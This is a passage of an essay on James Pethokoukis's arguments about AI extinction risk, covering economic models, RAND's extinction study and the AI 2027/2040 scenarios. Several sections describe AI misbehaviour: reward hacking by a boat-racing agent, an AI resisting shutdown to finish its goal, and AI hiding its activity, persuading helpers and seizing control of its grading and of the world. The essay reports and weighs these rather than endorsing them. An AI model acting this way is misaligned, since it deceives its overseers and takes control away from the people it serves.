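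The main uncertainty is whether safety spending would work. Jones's standard case assumes a 1 percent extinction risk over ten years and that spending could eliminate up to half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. In a draft from March 2025, he calculated that the best level of spending was 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Across many simulations with different assumptions, the average was above 8 percent, and at least 1 percent was justified in most cases. He gave no weight to future generations. When the risk was low and safety spending was ineffective, the best amount could be zero.

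The 15.8 percent figure looks much too high. Jones values eliminating the removable risk at 60 percent of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years would cost 158 percent. The draft appears to count the benefit in years of output and the cost in decades. A smaller program is easier to defend, especially for someone who thinks the risk is higher. If the risk is 5 percent, then on Jones's other assumptions the first dollars spent would return about twice their cost. One percent of GDP would be about $850 per American each year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the whole world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020.

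### When faster growth makes people safer

Two months before that essay, in "AI acceleration: the solution to AI risk," Pethokoukis had used a model more favorable to his case, from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). Two effective altruist organizations, Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism, helped fund the research, which offers one of the best theoretical arguments for acceleration.

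Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with dangers that come from having a technology, such as nuclear weapons or the ability to engineer pathogens. A growing society passes through each level of technology once, and its risk at that level depends on the danger per year and how long it stays. If a dangerous period carries a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, the total risk is 9.5 percent for a society that takes 100 years to get through it and 4.9 percent for one that takes 50. A society that stops halfway and stays there has roughly an even chance of destroying itself within 700 years.

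This argument works only if the yearly risk of catastrophe falls toward zero. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain at some point, and speed affects only when it happens.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect wealth to bring safety. As people grow richer, they lose less by giving up a little consumption, and they have more to protect. They therefore spend more on safety, and the yearly danger can rise and then fall, which the economists call an "existential risk Kuznets curve." People who expect a richer future also have reason to be more careful today. The curve depends on extra consumption quickly losing value as people grow richer, the same assumption that leads Growiec and Prettner's planner to refuse transformative AI. If Pethokoukis relies on that assumption to argue that wealth brings safety, he can't reject it when it supports refusing transformative AI.

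The argument fails when each advance brings its own danger. Suppose ten breakthroughs lie ahead and each has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe when someone first tries it. The total risk is 9.6 percent whether the breakthroughs take a century or 50 years. If rushing leaves less time for testing and doubles each risk, the total rises to 18 percent. Stopping after the first five would avoid the risks from the rest.

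Trammell and Aschenbrenner also discuss this case, and a later version of their paper gives it more prominence. When danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, faster growth increases this kind of risk, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). The safest growth rate can then have an upper limit, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology is dangerous. The new abstract, reposted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), calls that rate "typically positive" and possibly high. This is an argument against permanent stagnation, but it doesn't show that AI companies in 2026 are moving too slowly.

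Losing control of a superhuman system looks more like the risk from a dangerous breakthrough than the risk from a stockpile of weapons. Jones treats it as a one-time risk, and Growiec and Prettner treat part of it that way. So the time-saving argument is strongest for the existing dangers AI might reduce and weakest for the danger AI itself adds, which is the one Pethokoukis's title offers a solution to.

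The model also assumes that everything relevant to safety speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve only as time passes, however fast technology advances. In that example, a large enough acceleration turns a fair chance of survival into certain catastrophe. AI would fit the example if learning to control it takes years of work that more computing power can't shorten. AI might also do much of the safety research, in which case safety and capability would speed up together. But companies have weak incentives to use it for that. The Australian Treasury's 2026 lecture *The economics of human extinction* points out that a developer profits from greater capability, while much of the benefit of its safety work goes to rivals and to people not yet born.

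The philosopher David Thorstad criticized an earlier version of the model. According to *Summary*, an online digest of his paper, he objected that the model treated consumption as the source of risk, when new technology is the more likely cause. The 2024 version addresses this objection by tying risk directly to technology. Thorstad also doubted that spending more on safety would be enough, and that real governments would behave as well as the model's planner. Those doubts remain, and the second should trouble Pethokoukis especially, since he expects governments to regulate AI badly.

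### The paradox of p(doom)

Pethokoukis returned to Growiec and Prettner in September 2025, this time in agreement with them. His essay, listed in the Personal Learnings archive as "The paradox of p(doom): Why doomer talk makes policy action less likely," is based on their new paper, *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), about how extinction risk makes people impatient.

People who expect to die can still invest for the future, because their children may benefit. Extinction would leave no children to benefit, so Growiec and Prettner conclude that its probability belongs in the rate at which people discount the future. A project that will pay $100 in 50 years is worth about $37 today to someone who discounts by 2 percent a year. If that person also sees a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, the value drops to about $23. Projects that take decades to pay off, including some that would make extinction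 less likely, therefore become harder to justify.

The effect on AI safety could go either way. In Jones's model, a higher risk generally makes prevention more valuable, because there is more to prevent. Impatience outweighs this effect when people think catastrophe is coming whatever they do. Someone who believes AI will probably kill everyone unless governments act has a strong reason to demand action, and that belief is closer to what Yudkowsky argued when he called for a shutdown.

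The essay is also hard to reconcile with Pethokoukis's claim that frightening stories lead to excessive regulation, since discouraged people should demand fewer rules as well as less research. He could answer that impatience affects the two differently. Safety research costs money now and brings benefits later, so impatient people do too little of it. Much of what a ban gives up is growth that would have come decades later, so impatient people may not mind losing it. If so, fear would produce too many restrictions and too little prevention, which is roughly what he worries about.

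Growiec and Prettner's earlier model gives this answer partial support. With logarithmic utility and 30 percent growth, a planner who discounts the future by 1 percent a year would accept a 69 percent chance of immediate extinction, while one who discounts by 5 percent would accept only 34 percent, because the gains come later. When extinction is certain but delayed, the impatient planner is more willing to accept it, requiring at least 30 years before the end, compared with 85 for the patient one. Impatient people might therefore support a ban if they feared a sudden takeover this year, but oppose it if they expected a slow disaster. *The Paradox of Doom* is a theoretical paper, so it can't show how voters react to such warnings. Events in 2026 fit poorly with Pethokoukis's subtitle, since Congress considered stronger AI bills that year as warnings grew louder.

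## Evidence from AI systems, the economy and forecasts

An economic model can help a society decide how much extinction risk to accept, but someone has to estimate that risk. Pethokoukis doubts the risk is large. In 2025 he endorsed the argument that AI has no desires, and he wrote about a study that found extinction very hard to cause. By mid-2026 he was relying more on economics, objecting that a prominent scenario of rapid AI progress doesn't account for how slowly businesses and governments change.

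### Whether AI can want anything

The argument about desires comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In March 2025 Pethokoukis quoted a 2023 blog post in which Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error." Andreessen argued that animals have a drive to survive because they evolved through billions of years of competition, and that AI did not. He described AI as mathematics running on computers that people build, own and control, and concluded that it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Pethokoukis presented this as a deeper critique than his own complaints about Growiec and Prettner's assumptions.

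The usual case for AI risk doesn't require AI to have animal drives, which Andreessen may well be right to say it lacks. James Miller, a Smith College economist who calls himself a "free-market AI doomer," explained why on the *Faster, Please!* podcast in October 2025. He relied on instrumental convergence, AI researchers' name for the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather power and avoid shutdown. A chess program guards its queen because that helps it win more games, without any fear of losing the piece. Similarly, a system working on a year-long project might avoid a shutdown because it would leave the project unfinished.

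Miller conceded that past trends favor the optimists, since people have adapted well to most new technologies. He thought AI would break the trend because people would no longer be in charge. Better rifles leave an army under the same command, he said, but hiring mercenaries to run the whole army creates a new kind of danger.

Miller's argument also has gaps. It applies best to systems that plan far ahead and give little weight to anything besides their goal. A system that handles short tasks, or that has learned to stop when someone tells it to, may have little use for extra power. Miller also moved quickly from an AI that is indifferent to people to one that kills them, for example by building so many data centers that it poisons the atmosphere. People would object long before the air became deadly, so the AI would already have to be strong enough to ignore them.

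Some dangers don't require AI to want anything. Growiec and Prettner listed five ways advanced AI could lead to disaster, and Pethokoukis illustrated each with a short scenario from ChatGPT. In one, AI runs essential services for decades, people forget how to purify water or distribute food without it, and then it breaks down.

### When AI agents cheat

Researchers have long known about reward hacking, in which an AI agent earns a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent trained to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to go in circles, hitting the same few targets repeatedly. It outscored human players on average without finishing the race.

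This result fits badly with Andreessen's picture of AI as a tool that people control. The agent's makers wanted it to win races, but it learned to do something else. Someone relying on such an agent's work has little reason to care whether it "wants" a high score.

But cheating on a task is far from seizing power. The boat agent pursued no aim outside its game, gathered no resources and did not resist shutdown. For cheating to end in a takeover, models would have to cheat in ways their developers couldn't detect, and become capable enough to seize control of the grading and the computers it runs on. Developers can correct the cheating they notice, but may not be able to eliminate cheating entirely. An agent that cheated in only 1 percent of runs would still cheat 10,000 times in a million runs.

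### How hard it would be to kill everyone

An AI that did seek power might still be unable to exterminate people. RAND researchers examined this in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, described its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, because a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

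Nuclear war failed this test because some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter, even if an AI launched every one of the world's 12,000-plus warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

The researchers found engineered pandemics harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them too. The researchers could not say whether this was a likely route to extinction and did not rule it out.

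Climate engineering gave the most worrying result. Ordinary warming would leave people somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* reports that the researchers called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, though they were unsure what part AI would play. They added that an attacker could combine methods, such as by using nuclear weapons against the survivors of a pandemic.

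Vermeer's team concluded that AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running once there were no people left to maintain it.

According to Personal Learnings, Pethokoukis concluded in "3 ways that AI could kill us all" (July 2025) that governments should take such unlikely dangers seriously while continuing to regulate lightly. Several of Vermeer's recommendations fit that position because they target particular dangers: fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance, and research on AI safety. Vermeer also opposed shutting AI down because people care a great deal about its benefits, which is a judgment about what risks are worth taking and doesn't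 follow from calculations about warheads and gases.

The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND had used the wrong threshold, since conquerors seldom kill everyone. After German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked over whatever it did next. The Observatory also saw no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that humans had thought of.

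The point about control is good, because a permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. The Dutch example is weaker, since the Netherlands surrendered to a state whose army had already invaded. The Observatory suggested that an AI could hack banks and hire people to do its work, but one commenter complained that the Observatory's reply contained no concrete plan for killing everyone. Appeals to methods nobody has imagined are hard to answer because nobody can examine those methods.

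The argument about control is also why Miller and Vermeer disagree about accidents. Vermeer wrote that none of his scenarios could happen by accident, partly because an AI would have to hide its work from people who could stop it. In Miller's scenario, the poisoning of the atmosphere is a side effect, but it happens after people can no longer stop anything. RAND's study is therefore good evidence that a sudden massacre would be difficult, but much weaker evidence about a gradual takeover.

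### Economic brakes on rapid change

Pethokoukis no longer relies much on doubts about the technology. In July 2026, he wrote in *FP! Week In Review #41*, published by Faster, Please!, that AGI and superintelligence could happen, and "sooner rather than later." The same month, in *How fast is transformative AI approaching?*, he placed himself in what he calls the "Acela Corridor Consensus," after the train that links Washington, New York and Boston. Its members, mostly economists at banks, government agencies and think tanks, consider generative AI an important technology but see no strong evidence that it will soon transform life. He said that because he works among them, he constantly tries to find evidence that they are too cautious.

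Slow adoption is one reason for their caution. Pethokoukis told the researcher Tom Davidson in November 2025 that he pays more attention to how businesses use AI than to its test scores. Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, partly agreed with Pethokoukis. Mallaby said the best models had improved extraordinarily fast, but companies would need a long time to reorganize around them. He recalled old predictions that driverless taxis would soon be everywhere.

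A second brake would remain even if every company adopted AI tomorrow. Suppose a radiologist spends half the day reading scans and the other half examining patients and talking to other doctors. If AI reads every scan instantly, the radiologist can see at most twice as many patients. If AI takes over 90 percent of the work, the limit is ten times as many, because the last 10 percent takes as long as before. In general, if AI does a share *s* of the work in no time at all, output can rise to at most

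1 / (1 − *s*)

times its old level. The tasks that improve least limit the whole job, and the same is true of an economy in which software becomes nearly free but builders pour concrete at the old speed.

The limit disappears only if AI does everything, which is how Growiec and Prettner define transformative AI. So the argument doesn't rule out explosive growth, but it shows that such growth needs almost complete automation, including of physical work and jobs that voters may insist on keeping for people. Pethokoukis expects them to insist, and noted that Rhode Island had just regulated self-checkout machines to protect jobs.

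Other observers expect faster adoption. A speaker on *AI in 2040*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, said that AI was spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks did not seem to exist in practice. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gave a 25 percent chance that AGI would take less than three years to spread through society and a 50 percent chance that it would take less than ten.

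### AI 2027 and AI 2040

Pethokoukis used these economic arguments against AI 2040, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, described a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. Pethokoukis recounted the two endings of AI 2027 in *Superintelligence soon* (2026). In one, a superintelligence with the wrong goals kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, a small committee of company and government officials controls the superintelligence, and life becomes wonderful for most people, though the committee could rule as a dictatorship.

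The sequel, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, recommends a course for governments that it calls Plan A. Alexander, who wrote small parts of it, explained the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the United States and China first agree to track AI chips and move them into data centers that each side can inspect. Kokotajlo's team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country secretly training AI on the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. The two governments then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, stopping in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the most brilliant humans. Those systems work under guard on making superintelligence safe, and nobody builds a superintelligence until about 2040.

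Pethokoukis thought the scenario's economics were absurd. By his account, it has the US economy growing 50 percent in 2032 and an average of 100 percent a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12 percent. He adapted the legal maxim that a jury may disregard all the testimony of a witness who lies about one thing, proposing that a scenario with one absurd premise may be absurd throughout.

Pethokoukis has good grounds for doubting AI 2040's growth numbers. An economy that doubles every year for five years ends up 32 times as large. In a growth model from RAND, AI that could fully replace human workers raised annual growth by an average of 3.8 percentage points more than AI that only assisted them. The most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* has GDP 32 percent higher by 2030. Both would be historic changes, but they are far below what AI 2040 describes.

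But the scenario's argument about risk would be the same if every growth figure were cut to 5 percent. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing, and the danger is that AI systems improve themselves faster than anyone can control them. The economy is supposed to grow by half two years later, in the version of the future where the plan works.

The growth does matter to the plan's appeal. Alexander argues that powerful AI would create a surplus big enough to satisfy everyone, and in the scenario each citizen's payment rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. If the economy grew slowly, the plan would have much less to offer people who had lost their jobs. Pethokoukis's criticism also somewhat weakens the forecasters' credibility, because people who underestimate obstacles in the economy may underestimate them in AI research too. Their record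 is mixed. Alexander credits AI 2027 with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026, but that scenario had superintelligence arriving around the end of 2027.

Pethokoukis also complained that the plan returned to the mood of the 2023 pause letter. Plan A does partly resemble the letter, but it lets AI improve for years before stopping. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor.

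### Slow adoption and fast research

By mid-2026, businesses were using AI unevenly. Mallaby told Faster, Please! in July that it was already very helpful for writing code but was only beginning to help in fields such as law and call centers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

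Progress inside the laboratories looked much faster. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. In March, they completed 23 percent. Using OpenAI's data, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

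AI research also has bottlenecks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If AI did 46 percent of a laboratory's work instantly, the laboratory could go at most 1.9 times as fast, because the rest of the work would take as long as before, as in the radiologist example. At 23 percent, the limit is 1.3 times. These estimates treat the tasks as typical of all research, which they probably are not. Pethokoukis wrote in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?* (May 2026) that both the evidence for self-improving AI and the bottlenecks are real.

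Even so, AI research probably has fewer bottlenecks than most of the economy, as Davidson explained on Pethokoukis's podcast. Automating a car company involves a long supply chain and know-how that exists only in workers' heads. Researchers at an AI company work on computers, and much of their work is coding, where an automatic test can often show whether an attempt succeeded. They can also make AI more capable without building anything physical. Davidson cited an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of running a given AI system falls between tenfold and a thousandfold in a year. Once AI can do the research itself, each saving lets a company run more copies of it on the same chips, and those copies look for further savings. Davidson thought this would still take a couple of substantial breakthroughs.

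An AI system can therefore become dangerous while most companies are still working out how to use its predecessor. A group of hackers with access to a capable model could do harm whether or not hospitals and law firms have adopted it. Pethokoukis has himself published a version of this distinction, in an October 2025 interview with the economist Samuel Hammond, who wanted government to encourage the spread of AI through the economy and to closely watch the companies building the most advanced models.

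Slow adoption still gives some protection. If customers don't pay, investors will eventually stop funding larger models. The last item on RAND's list, an AI that can keep running without people, would require machines to operate power plants, chip factories and mines. That automation faces all the obstacles Pethokoukis describes. Those obstacles would delay an AI that meant to kill everyone more than one that only needed people to obey it.

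### How far experts disagree

Expert estimates of p(doom) range from zero to nearly 100 percent. Growiec and Prettner compiled a list of them in early 2025, which Pethokoukis reprinted. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, put the figure at zero. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano put it at about 50 percent, and Yudkowsky put it close to 100. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had given figures of roughly 10 to 25 percent while continuing to build the technology. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 9 percent, with AI accounting for about 8 percentage points. The estimates don't all refer to the same event or period, which may explain part of the spread.

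According to Rodriguez and Cox, the scenario's creators give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it does. He supports his plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

Pethokoukis prefers to look at markets. He told Miller that bond investors did not seem to expect a transformation, since a coming boom should raise the demand for capital and push up interest rates. Miller said he might be right about bonds but pointed to the stock market, where Nvidia had become the world's most valuable company. Neither market provides much evidence about extinction risk, because investors could not collect on a bet that humanity would go extinct.

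Forecasters also have to decide which abilities matter. Davidson said on Pethokoukis's podcast that an AI could take over AI research without being able to control a robot body, charm people or solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. A forecast of when AI will match people at everything may therefore give a date too late to warn that AI is about to take over AI research.

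In October 2025, Miller guessed that superintelligence would arrive, and people would lose control, within three years. If people are still in control at the end of 2028, that will count heavily against his forecast, but not against estimates without such a deadline.
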